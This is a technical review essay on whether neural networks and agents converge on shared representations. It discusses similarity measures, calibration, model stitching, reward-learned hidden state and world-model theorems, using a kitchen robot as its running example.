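They also checked whether the original trend had continued in newer language models. It had not continued on benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge, where a straight line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment worse than the newer models' average did. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to predicting text. All these tests used vision models from a single family, so they don't show what happens when both the language models and the vision models improve.

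Missing detail in captions explains only part of the gap between images and text. On another set of images, the team measured the agreement between each pair of models as the rank correlation between their lists of pairwise distances. Longer captions raised the agreement between vision and language models, but the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words, when agreement was still only 51–58% of that between two vision models. The figure was 83–92% when measured by CKA, because CKA depends mostly on the few directions in which the representations vary most.

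A kitchen robot mostly needs beliefs about fine distinctions. It sees the same room all day, so its observations resemble a dense collection of near-duplicates, and moving a mug from one shelf to another changes only a small part of each image. Agreement on how to separate kitchens from cars wouldn't help with this. But two robots that both use cameras are more like two vision models than like a vision model and a language model, and agreement between vision models holds up much better.

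### Which links, or how long

Gröger and colleagues found that neighbour agreement survives calibration and CKA mostly doesn't. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison doesn't separate two differences between the measures. Neighbour agreement is local and considers only which inputs are related, while CKA is global and also depends on the size of each similarity.

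To separate the two, they needed a global score that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the inputs into one network with the smallest total length. Their score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. In the six-photograph example, model A's tree joins the sink pair to the shelf pair and the shelf pair to the dishwasher pair. Model B's tree also joins the sink pair to the shelf pair, but through different photographs, and it joins the sink pair to the dishwasher pair. Both trees link the two photographs of each place, so they share three of their five links.

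On the same 204 pairs of models, the tree score rose with model size and survived calibration. Its rank correlation with mKNN was 0.968. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the overall network of relations.

They then required the lengths of shared links to agree as well. Each shared link received the weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A - \log D_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

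where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the link's lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and a smaller $\tau$ is stricter (this $\tau$ has nothing to do with the calibration threshold). For neighbours, the score kept 86% of its original value at $\tau=1$, 39% at 0.1 and 6% at 0.01. The tree score fell at almost the same rate.

The last figure makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because at $\tau=0.01$ a link whose lengths differ by 5% loses more than 99% of its weight. A rough calculation that ignores the calibration and the choice of layers gives almost the same three figures (86%, 38% and 6%) if the mismatches follow an exponential distribution with an average of about 16%. The trend with model size also flattened as the standard became stricter, which is more informative because it means that larger models agreed more about which inputs are related but not much more about exact distances.

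Disagreement about distances should matter little to the designer, because they fit a belief head to one agent at a time and it can adapt to that agent's scale. The designer needs the agent to tell the situations apart. For a belief such as which shelf the mug is on, this requirement is closer to agreement about relations than about distances.

### Criteria of different strength

These studies reached different conclusions about largely the same models. In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argued that much of the conflict comes from testing for different things. They arrange the tests by strength, where a stronger test is one that only models passing the weaker test can pass. A simplified version looks like this:

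| What two models must agree on | Where it comes in |
| --- | --- |
| Each input's nearest neighbours | The evidence of Huh and colleagues, and the tests of Koepke and colleagues |
| The links of the spanning tree | The global score of You and colleagues |
| The order of all distances, from shortest to longest | Implies exact agreement on both of the above |
| All distances, up to a common scale | CKA, which Gröger and colleagues calibrated |
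| All distances | The theory of Huh and colleagues |

Comparing neighbours and comparing spanning trees are both weak tests of agreement between models, and passing one doesn't guarantee passing the other. The full Platonic hypothesis requires the strongest kind of agreement, but the main evidence for it comes from one of the weakest tests.

The spanning tree adds little in practice. A tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and all three shared links in the example were of this kind. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models. They also make up about 85% of each tree, so a high percentage was almost guaranteed. The number of other shared links exceeded chance for nearly all pairs of models but showed no clear trend with model size. The evidence for global convergence in spanning trees is therefore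 weaker than the high correlation with mKNN suggests.

Shi and colleagues partly disagree with Koepke and colleagues about what the fall in mKNN on larger collections means. With a fixed $k$, the tenth neighbour in a larger collection is closer to the query, so the test compares the models over shorter distances. When Shi and colleagues increased the collection 64-fold, from 256 to 16,384 images, the typical score between vision and language models fell about 11-fold, from 0.091 to 0.0085. Their fitted slopes imply a fall of roughly 2.4-fold for pairs of vision models, and almost none for copies of one language model trained from different random starting points. A score due to chance alone would fall 64-fold. I think both groups are right. The change of scale explains why the score can fall, but the much larger fall between vision and language models shows that they disagree about fine detail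 much more than two copies of one model do.

Shi and colleagues also tested a more hopeful explanation for low CKA, that two models might agree on the order of all distances but stretch them differently. Such models would have identical neighbours but a CKA below 1. The team fitted a straight line between the two models' squared distances, then allowed any increasing curve instead, which explained only about another 0.1% of the mismatch. Pretrained vision and language models therefore disagree about which pairs of inputs are further apart, not just by how much.

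### How calibration can reverse a trend

The same paper challenges the finding that convergence in CKA largely vanishes after calibration. The chance level of CKA depends on how many directions a layer's representations effectively use, which differs between layers. When the calibration takes the highest score over all layers in each shuffle, the layers with the highest chance levels largely determine the threshold. The observed maximum may come from a different layer, where chance contributes much less.

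Suppose a small model has a highest CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, while a larger model has 0.45 and 0.25. Their calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.27. The larger model scores lower after calibration because one of its layers, perhaps not the one that matched best, uses more directions, which raises the model's threshold.

Shi and colleagues measured the trend with model size in four families of language models:

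| Family | CKA trend before calibration | After calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Here 1 means that the score always rises with size and −1 that it always falls. The trend vanished, shrank or reversed in the three families where the threshold grew at least as fast as the score. It persisted in Pythia, where the score grew faster. When the team instead fixed the layer in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, calibration did not change the sign of the trend in any of the four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

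That conclusion seems right to me, but the LLaMA-1 reversal is weak evidence on its own. It rests on three model sizes, which can appear in only six orders, so no trend across them could be statistically significant. The team also predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would keep its sign if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it reversed again, to −0.88.

Another of their checks tested the effect of clipping. Most of these studies follow Huh and colleagues in clipping unusually large activations before comparing models. Without clipping, the trends in the middle layers of BLOOMZ reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mKNN. This should concern everyone in the dispute, because it shows that the trend in neighbour agreement, which had survived calibration, can depend on a preprocessing step.

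A designer should choose the layer, the preprocessing and the number of neighbours before looking at any scores. The layer to compare is the one the belief head will read from, because a high score between two networks at other layers doesn't help.

### Untrained networks and reasoning

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. For the 14 smaller models, the average CKA was 0.612 between trained networks and 0.864 between randomly initialised ones. By this measure, the trained networks were less alike than the untrained ones, the opposite of what we would expect if training makes models converge.

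The chance effects described above can't easily explain this, because neighbour overlap showed the same pattern (0.592 for untrained networks and 0.435 for trained ones) and its chance level was below 0.01. Usama and Chang attribute it to shared architecture. Even an untrained transformer passes on information about the words in its input, and different transformers do so in similar ways. But the comparison may depend on which layers are averaged, since the paper also reports a CKA of 0.944 for the middle layers of trained networks.

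The trained models were much more alike in their earlier layers than in their later ones. Usama and Chang divided each network at the first layer where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics. CKA was higher when two models gave different answers than when they gave the same one.

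Models can represent a question similarly and still arrive at different answers. A designer who finds that two robots have similar early layers has learned something about how they process images, but perhaps little about what they believe when they decide where to reach. An untrained copy of the robot's network is an easy control to run. If it scores as high as the trained network on the similarity measure, the similarity isn't evidence of anything the robots learned.

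Usama and Chang also looked for one shared variable, whether the model's answer would be correct. A probe trained on one model predicted another model's correctness with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the probe's directions from the activations changed 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a larger test. They conclude that models share this information but hardly use it. I put less weight on this result than on the others, partly because the probe was only about three percentage points better than that baseline. Correctness is also an odd variable to test, since a model can work out an answer without representing whether it will be right.

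### From similar geometry to a shared variable

Both scores average over everything that the models represent, so two models can score high and still disagree about any one variable. Suppose a designer has eleven photographs of each of 100 kitchen scenes, and in each scene the mug is clean in some photographs and dirty in others. Two robots group the photographs by scene. With $k=10$, the nearest neighbours of each photograph are the other ten of the same scene for both robots, so mKNN is exactly 1, even if one robot separates clean mugs from dirty ones within each scene and the other ignores the difference.

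Two robots can also have a low score even when they share the variable that the designer cares about. Suppose each robot represents the mug's position and the kettle's temperature, which vary independently, as two separate numbers. In the first robot, the mug's number varies ten times as much as the kettle's, and in the second the reverse is true. Their CKA is 0.02. A linear belief head could still read both variables perfectly from either robot, because it can multiply the number that varies less by ten.

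Trained networks, at least simple ones, can contain the same information but arrange it differently. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders, which compress an input with one matrix and reconstruct it with another. The second matrix can undo any reversible linear change made by the first, so training doesn't determine the geometry of the compressed representation. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs of runs met the team's standards for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA, however much training data they had. When the team added weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pairs with enough data reliably agreed. With or without the penalty, two networks that reconstruct the same data as well as possible contain the same information, which a linear readout can recover.

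Even perfect agreement between models would not show what they are representing. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have no consensus on what the representations converge to.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure isn't enough to establish what two systems represent, and connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. Suppose two robots both have an internal feature that responds to mugs and, in poor light, to small bowls. The feature might represent mugs and sometimes respond in error, or it might represent "mug or dimly lit bowl" and always respond correctly. Comparing the robots can't show which is true, because they respond identically either way. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need to account for how a system uses its representations in a task.

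Stitching joins the early layers of one trained model to the late layers of another through a small adapter, and tests whether the combined model still works. Huh and colleagues cite experiments from 2015 in which early layers of vision models were more interchangeable than later ones. A successful stitch shows that one model's late layers can use what the other model's early layers provide. But stitching tests the whole representation at once, and a stitched robot could make tea well even if neither half represented whether the mug is clean. To find out whether two robots share that variable, the designer has to label some mugs as clean or dirty and look for the variable in each robot separately.

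## Whether agents that act converge on the same state

Most of the models compared so far label images or predict text, and none of them acts. A kitchen robot forms its internal state by learning to predict what its actions will do, by learning to earn reward, or both. A system trained to predict has to keep whatever affects its predictions, but one trained on reward can drop anything that doesn't affect its return.

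### World models on different encoders

A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will change when an agent acts. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models converge when they receive different visual features. They used DINO-WM, a design in which an encoder turns each camera image into features and a predictor uses recent features and actions to predict the features of the next image. A planner then simulates many sequences of actions and chooses the one whose predicted outcome is closest to an image of the goal.

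The team kept the predictor design fixed, a six-layer transformer, and varied the encoder. They used four sizes of DINOv2 (trained on images without labels), SigLIP (trained to match images with captions), MAE (trained to fill in missing parts of images) and ResNet, an older convolutional network. The encoders stayed frozen while the predictors learned five simulated tasks: two navigation tasks (PointMaze and Wall), pushing a block (PushT), moving a rope (Rope) and moving a pile of loose particles (Granular).

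As their reference model, the team chose the predictor on the smallest DINOv2 after ten passes through the training data (epochs), because it planned well on all the tasks. They measured neighbour overlap (mKNN) between the reference and each other predictor at epochs 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10. The SigLIP and MAE predictors moved clearly closer to the reference on most tasks. The larger DINOv2 predictors started close and moved a little closer, and ResNet's overlap stayed among the lowest.

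Learning to predict seems to create some agreement among the predictors, rather than only passing on the partial agreement that already existed among their encoders. In most cases, similarity fell between the raw encoder features and the predictors at epoch 1, then often rose again by epoch 10. The predictors weren't drifting back towards their encoders, since on Rope and Granular some came to resemble their own encoder less and the other predictors more. But the rise after epoch 1 doesn't establish that the predictors ended up more alike than the encoders had been.

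More training did not reliably increase the agreement. The team checked four of the models again at around epochs 20, 30 and 50. The models ranked in broadly the same order, but individual scores rose, fell or levelled off depending on the model and the task.

Li and colleagues attribute the ResNet exception to architecture. Every predictor was a transformer, so the difference must come from the features that ResNet supplies. But the ResNet model also planned worst on four of the five tasks, with a success rate of 0.26 on PushT against 0.90 for the reference model, so its low similarity might reflect poor learning rather than architecture. On the fifth task, PointMaze, it planned slightly better than three of the four DINOv2 models, and a plot of its hidden states looked more like the other models'.

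### Joining two predictors

The team also stitched predictors together by joining the first three layers of one model to the last three of another. They froze these layers and trained only small adapters at the join and the output. The table gives the share of planning trials that each combination completed.

| First three layers | Last three layers | PointMaze | Wall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
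| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

Without stitching, DINOv2 and SigLIP both scored 1.00 on PointMaze, and scored 0.90 and 0.86 respectively on Wall. MAE scored 0.88 on PointMaze, but its Wall score is 0.56 in the paper's results table and 0.66 in the text. ResNet is missing because its features didn't fit the interface the other predictors share.

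The PointMaze results are good evidence of compatibility. But the adapters have some capacity of their own, so a combination with untrained early layers would be a useful control. On Wall, success depended heavily on where the team cut the models. When DINOv2 came before SigLIP, the success rate was 0.30 with one DINOv2 layer, 0.38 with two and 0.62 with three. The team used this pair to choose the cut for all the other pairs.

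MAE's weakness on Wall can't fully explain the failures when MAE supplies the early layers. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to this weakness, since an adapter can't supply information that the early layers never had. But MAE's last three layers receive only what its first three pass on, and the complete model still succeeds more than half the time. The early layers must therefore contain much of what planning needs, but in a form that the adapter and SigLIP's late layers couldn't use.

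The paper also reports a retention score, which divides the stitched success rate by the product of the two models' own rates. This score favors weak models, because two models that each succeed half the time would get a perfect score if they succeeded a quarter of the time when stitched together. SigLIP in front of MAE on Wall scores 0.50/(0.86 × 0.56), or 104%, although the combination succeeded less often than either model alone.

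MAE planned worse than DINOv2, even though its prediction loss was about a hundred times lower. The two losses aren't directly comparable because they are computed on different features. Li and colleagues also suggest that distances between MAE's features correspond poorly to distances that matter for the task. This would harm a planner that ranks outcomes by distance, but it would matter less to a belief head.

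The team limits its conclusions to models with frozen encoders on five simulated tasks and says neither test proves that the models recovered physical laws.

### Joining policies trained on reward

Policies trained on reward have no prediction target in common. In *R3L*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) studied such policies in CarRacing, a game in which an agent drives round a track it sees from above. They split each policy into an encoder, made up of the image-processing layers, and a controller, made up of the remaining layers, then joined encoders to controllers from other training runs.

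Directly joining halves of two separately trained policies failed. When the two policies had been trained on the same green track with different random seeds, the joined policy scored 175 on average, compared with 829 for an intact policy. R3L solves this by describing each observation by its similarities to a set of reference observations and training the controllers on those descriptions. Because this changes how the policies learn, R3L's success isn't direct evidence about what ordinary policies share.

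In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) mapped one encoder's outputs to another's without changing how either was trained. They collected pairs of frames that show the same moment under two visual conditions, for example by replaying the same actions on green and red grass. They then used these pairs to fit an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant shift. The scores in the last column come from the 2024 study.

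| Combination in CarRacing | Joined directly | Joined by an affine map | Intact policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green grass, different seeds | 175 | 822 | 829 |
| Encoder from red grass, controller from green grass | 157 | 859 | 854 |
| Encoder from a distant camera, controller from the normal camera | 152 | 714 | 872 |
| Encoder from the normal task, controller trained to drive slowly | 148 | 764 | 996 |
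| Encoder from the normal task, controller with its action buttons rearranged | 106 | 846 | 879 |

So the image features of policies with different seeds, colours and controls differed by little more than an affine map. The loss was larger for the distant camera and for slow driving, where results also varied a lot between runs.

The method worked much less well in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Joined policies scored between 8 and 52 under normal gravity, whereas intact ones scored about 200. With controllers trained under weaker gravity, the joined policies scored below −200, only slightly better than with no map. Yet in both games the affine map brought matched frames to an average cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that landing is sensitive to small mismatches. A high average similarity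 can therefore hide differences that cause the agent to fail.

These policies also had very little to remember. Each one received four consecutive frames, and its network was cut straight after the image-processing layers, so the transferred features mostly described the visible track. Every variation of the driving task requires the agent to see the same track. The experiments therefore hardly test whether agents with different rewards would keep the same belief about a mug behind a cupboard door.

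### When reward teaches a hidden state

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) studies tasks that require memory. One example is a light with several switches and a robot that can hear every click but can't see the bulb. On a random half of the steps, the robot chooses whether to flip a switch, and chance decides on the rest. The robot earns 1 if the light is off at the end and 0 otherwise. If the light is off at the start, the robot only has to know whether the number of flips so far is even.

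This corresponds to Allchin's parity task. In general, each of his tasks has a hidden state $q$ and a fixed rule $\delta(q,a)$ for how the symbol $a$ changes it. He knows the rule, so he can calculate the best possible chance of success with $r$ steps left:

$$V(q,r) = c\,\max_a V(\delta(q,a),r-1) + (1-c)\,\mathbb{E}_a V(\delta(q,a),r-1)$$

Here $c$ is the chance that the agent controls a step, and $V(q,0)$ is 1 if the final state earns the reward and 0 otherwise. In the light example, a robot that controls the last step can always succeed, and one that doesn't succeeds half the time. The best possible success rate is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Random play has a success rate of 0.5, which is 67% of the best possible rate. Allchin reports every reward as a share of the optimum.

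He measured knowledge of the hidden state with a linear probe on the policy's features. Its recovery score is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - m}{1 - m}$$

where $m$ is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. The numerator on its own is the probe gap. A recurrent network trained directly to predict the state reached perfect accuracy, so when a reward-trained network of the same type failed, the network's capacity wasn't to blame.

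The outcome depended a lot on the learning algorithm. With A2C, a simple algorithm, agents on the parity task never did better than random play, even after five times the usual amount of training, and the probe detected almost nothing. On a task that required counting in threes, the same extra training raised reward from 51% to 95% of the optimum and the probe gap from 0.02 to 0.34. With PPO, a stronger algorithm, agents learned part of the parity state in the usual amount of training.

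In these tasks, binary digits arrive one at a time, and the agent is rewarded if the finished number is divisible by $k$. The hidden state is the remainder when the number so far is divided by $k$. Allchin then added a loss for predicting this state, which is the simplest form of belief supervision.

| $k$ | Reward with PPO alone | Change when the state is supervised | Probe gap from PPO alone, as a share of the supervised gap |
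| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.97 | −0.01 | 83% |
| 3 | 0.94 | +0.03 | 99% |
| 5 | 0.72 | +0.26 | 52% |
| 7 | 0.65 | +0.36 | 61% |
| 9 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 55% |
| 11 | 0.46 | +0.43 | 31% |

Supervision adds almost nothing for $k=2$ and $k=3$, where the agent already learns most of the state from reward, and it helps most where the agent fails to learn the state that way. This complicates the idea of supervising variables that the agent would have formed anyway, because the variables it would form with the same algorithm and budget are the ones that least need supervision. A more useful test is whether stronger or longer-trained agents form the variable, because supervision could then give a weaker agent the same state sooner.

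One property of a task often predicted failure before any training. Allchin calls a task a permutation automaton if no symbol sends two states to the same state. The light is an example, since every flip reverses it and nothing resets it. Washing a mug, by contrast, makes it clean whatever its history, so a robot that remembers the last wash can ignore everything before it. Across 153 randomly generated tasks, the average recovery score was below 0.5 for 86 of the 103 permutation automata and for 20 of the other 50. Allchin suggests that reward gives too little credit for early actions. One random flip later in the episode makes on and off equally likely, whatever the robot did before.

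Agents rarely did well without the state. Among the 106 tasks with low recovery, the median reward was 48% of the optimum, and reward reached 85% on only two. This is encouraging for convergence, because the agents that succeeded here usually had the same variable. But having the state didn't guarantee success. On a task that rewards sequences ending in 1000, the probe gap was 0.62 but reward was only 41% of the optimum.

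Allchin also tried a method that doesn't require labels from a simulator. On the task with $k=5$, he gave the agent an extra signal that identified the state 10% of the time and was noise otherwise. The signal alone raised reward to 0.90. Training the agent to predict the signal as well raised reward to 0.93 and the probe gap from 0.38 to 0.47. The prediction loss made a bigger difference on much longer sequences, where it raised reward from 0.61 to 0.80. This somewhat supports the earlier suggestion of using a robot's own later observations as labels.

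Allchin points out that his tasks do not involve beliefs in the strict sense, because the agent's observations always determine the hidden state. The tasks test whether an agent learns to calculate and remember a fact, not whether it learns to weigh uncertain evidence. The reward in these tasks also depends on most of the hidden state, which would rarely be true of the reward for a kitchen task.

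### Two robots that merge different states

Bisimulation is a precise way to say which distinctions a reward makes relevant. Group the states of the world so that any two states $s$ and $s'$ in the same group satisfy, for every action $a$ and every group $C$,

$$R(s,a) = R(s',a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{u\in C} T(s,a,u) = \sum_{u\in C} T(s',a,u)$$

where $R$ is the reward and $T$ gives the transition probabilities. States in the same group earn the same reward now and have the same chances of moving to each group next, so no sequence of actions can ever make their expected rewards differ. The coarsest grouping that satisfies both conditions is the smallest description of the world that predicts reward under every plan. Predictive states are similar but have to predict all future observations, not just reward.

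Suppose a kitchen has only two changing facts. A mug is on the shelf or in the sink, and a kettle is hot or cold. Between steps there is a 10% chance that somebody moves the mug and, independently, a 20% chance that the kettle changes, whatever the robot does. Three robots work in this kitchen:

- The mug robot earns a point whenever it points to the place where the mug is.
- The kettle robot earns a point for sounding an alarm when the kettle is hot and loses one for sounding it when the kettle is cold.
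- The tea robot earns a point for pointing to the mug, but only while the kettle is hot.

The letters in the table mark the groups that each robot's reward produces.

| State of the kitchen | Mug robot | Kettle robot | Tea robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mug on shelf, kettle hot | A | A | A |
| Mug on shelf, kettle cold | A | B | B |
| Mug in sink, kettle hot | B | A | C |
| Mug in sink, kettle cold | B | B | D |

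The mug robot can merge hot with cold, and the kettle robot can merge shelf with sink. In the long run their variables are independent, so someone who knew everything the mug robot needs to remember would know nothing about the kettle. Both robots could be optimal in the same kitchen without sharing any variable.

The tea robot has to distinguish all four states, although no action is rewarded while the kettle is cold. If the mug is on the shelf and the kettle is cold, there is an 18% chance that pointing to the shelf will be rewarded at the next step and a 2% chance that pointing to the sink will. If the mug is in the sink, these chances are reversed.

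Each robot so far uses some of the variables on a common list, which the basic universality claim allows. Reward can also favour a variable that nobody would put on the list. A fourth robot might earn points for signalling when exactly one of two facts is true, that the mug is on the shelf or that the kettle is hot. It can merge the first state in the table with the last, and the middle two with each other. From every state, this variable has a 26% chance of changing between steps, so the robot doesn't need to remember the mug and the kettle separately. Few real rewards look like this, but tracking only the merged states would be optimal for this one.

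Other definitions merge more than bisimulation does. Value equivalence, a criterion for world models, treats two models as equivalent if they give the same expected returns for a chosen set of policies, even if their other predictions differ. To check his results, Allchin used another rule that merges states if they have the same optimal value and best actions for every number of remaining steps. This didn't change which tasks he classified as failures.

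Reward can also require less precision than a belief head does. When it acts, the kettle robot only has to know whether the chance of hot water is above 50%. It still has a reason to keep the exact probability if more evidence may arrive, because the same observation could lower a 55% chance below 50% but leave a 95% chance above it.

All these groupings are minimums. Reward alone doesn't stop the mug robot from also representing the kettle, and the features that transferred between driving tasks may have contained more than any one of those tasks needed. But *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes a "simplicity bias" hypothesis, that training by gradient descent tends to produce structurally simple representations. If this is right, agents with the same reward may drop the same details, but agents with different rewards would be less likely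 to keep variables that only the others need.

### Agents with many goals

A household robot has to run many errands. A robot that must do the jobs of both the mug robot and the kettle robot can't merge any of the four states, so a wide enough range of tasks might lead every capable agent to the same full model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem of this kind in *General agents contain world models*.

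Their agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, and chooses actions to achieve it. Goals can have up to $n$ steps and can offer alternatives. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The theorem says that anyone who can query the agent with different goals can then estimate every transition probability $P$ in its environment, with an error of at most

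$$|\hat{P}-P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose that whenever a robot leaves a mug on the counter, there is a 10% chance that someone moves it. With $\delta = 0.1$, a robot that meets the standard for goals of up to 11 steps must encode this probability to within 0.14, and one that meets it for goals of up to 101 steps must encode it to within 0.045. Two robots that both meet the 101-step standard must therefore encode probabilities within 0.09 of each other, however their designers trained them.

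In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. The robot will leave the mug on the counter 100 times. If it starts by raising its left arm, it succeeds if people move the mug at most $k$ times. If it starts by raising its right arm, it succeeds if they move it more than $k$ times. A capable robot raises its right arm when $k$ is small and its left arm when $k$ is large. If it switches at around $k=10$, its behaviour contains an estimate of about 10% for the chance that people move the mug.

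The theorem requires agents that can handle long goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal about the next step even if its choices put no useful bound on any transition probability. In an experiment on a random environment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered more accurate models from agents that could handle longer goals. The average error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the goal length, even though the agents failed completely at some goals and so didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

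The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions if $\delta$ is below one half. It also shows that an agent needs to succeed only at a much smaller set of goals, those with two alternatives.

Cifuentes's extension concerns knowledge of how the world changes rather than of its current state, though it seems to cover the kind of robot that belief supervision is for. A world model in these theorems is a set of transition probabilities, so a robot could know that people move 10% of the mugs it leaves on the counter without knowing where any particular mug is now. In Cifuentes's proof, the optimal agent can ignore its observations after its first action and move at random, because the goals have no deadline and it will eventually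 reach every state. It can even achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. He notes that a penalty for taking longer might make the theorem false, and that an agent whose goals refer only to its observations needn't know the underlying world at all.

The theorems also start from a given list of states and require the agent to handle goals that mention any of them. If every goal is about the mug, and the kettle doesn't affect the mug, an agent can succeed at goals of any length without modelling the kettle. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly notes that a useful world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of its environment. Many tasks lead agents towards the same model only to the extent that the tasks together depend on the same distinctions.

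Choosing the kitchen robot's training tasks is therefore part of choosing its belief variables. A designer who wants the robot to track the mug can give it errands that fail when it looks in the wrong place, with time limits that rule out searching every cupboard. This is harder for "clean enough", because the errands would have to include people with different standards and the reward would have to depend on whose mug it is.

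## Whether convergence reflects the world or shared training

Besides training tasks, two robots may share recordings, a network design and a learning algorithm, and any of these could lead them to the same variables. The cause determines how far the agreement extends. If two robots track the mug because its location affects so much else in a kitchen, a third robot with different sensors will probably track it too, but it may not if the first two track the mug because they learned from the same recordings.

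### Four explanations

A gas is the clearest case of agreement caused by the environment. Suppose someone asks how fast one particle in a sealed box of gas will be moving in an hour. A being that knew every particle's exact starting position and velocity could calculate the answer. Anyone else can only give a range of likely speeds based on the gas's energy, because collisions magnify small errors until nothing else about the starting state helps. A slightly better physicist would still use energy. A kitchen, by contrast, can be summarized in many ways, some better than others, and the summaries an agent tracks could depend heavily on its architecture and goals.

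Another explanation is that the models learned from people. Vision models train on photographs that people chose to take, and language models train on text about many of the same things. Cameras record roughly the wavelengths that human eyes detect. Two models that agree about cars may have learned what people's photographs of cars have in common with their writing about cars.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025; not the Li who led the world-model study) tested the effects of shared data and shared tasks in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*. They trained pairs of small networks and varied the share of training examples each pair had in common, from none to all. The similarity of the networks' representations, measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA), generally rose with that share, even on kinds of images and text that neither network had seen. But even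 the networks with no examples in common were trained on parts of the same collection, so this experiment doesn't show what happens when their data come from different sources.

The team varied only the task by using images that each combine a shape, a digit and a colour. One network might learn to name the shape while the other named the digit, or both might learn to name all three attributes. CKA rose with the number of attributes that both networks learned to name. However, networks with no attribute in common sorted the images into only 8 or 10 classes, while those with all three in common sorted them into 800. Networks that have to keep more information about the image may resemble one another for that reason alone. Two networks that both learned only the shape would have been a useful comparison.

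Li and colleagues conclude that sharing both data and tasks has the strongest effect, because the mutual information between overlap and CKA was 0.360 for data, 0.566 for tasks and 0.747 for both. These figures measure how well overlap predicts CKA, not how much it raises CKA, and the task figure comes from a different dataset. The ranking is therefore weaker evidence than the upward trends.

Architecture and optimisation could also produce agreement. Networks of similar design tend to learn similar solutions, and even untrained ones can resemble one another. Li and colleagues compared only networks with the same architecture, so they couldn't determine how much of the similarity the architecture caused.

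The last explanation concerns simple statistics of the data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* models a network's representation of an object $x$ as

$$f(x) = A\,\big(z(x)\odot m(x)\big) + \eta$$

Here $z(x)$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which attributes the object has, and it is the same for every network. The other terms can differ between networks: $m(x)$ is how strongly the network expresses each attribute, $A$ gives each attribute a direction, and $\eta$ is error. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. When the error is small and the directions are nearly at right angles, two objects are close together if they share many attributes. Two networks can then give an object the same neighbours but at different distances, which fits the measurements described earlier.

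Two findings support the model. Features extracted by sparse autoencoders were often more alike across networks than the raw representations were, and representations of common words were more alike across networks than those of rare words. The noise seemed to be inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have about ten times the noise.

This describes what networks share but does little to explain why, because the model takes $z$ as given. Its result about neighbours also assumes that every network expresses each of an object's attributes with at least a minimum strength. The mug robot from the previous section, which can ignore whether the kettle is hot, would violate that assumption.

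The four explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations for a new agent:

| Cause of agreement | New sensors | New data | Greater scale or ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structure in the environment | Agreement lasts if the sensors reveal the same variables | Agreement lasts if the environment is similar | Agreement grows where agents had missed something |
| Human-made data | Agreement falls if the sensors record what people don't | Agreement falls, even in a similar environment | Agents agree more about what the data contain |
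| Architecture and optimisation | Agreement lasts if the design and training stay the same | Agreement partly lasts for the same reason | Agreement may change with size, whatever the data |
| Linear statistics | Agreement changes if the sensors reveal other attributes | Agreement is weakest for things that are rare in the data | More data reduces noise and raises agreement |

### Evidence that separates them

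AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, yet researchers still found human chess concepts in it, as Erik and colleagues note. So some human concepts can be learned without human-made data, although AlphaZero shared the board and the rules with human players. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on data from artificial random processes, and these also formed beliefs that theory had predicted.

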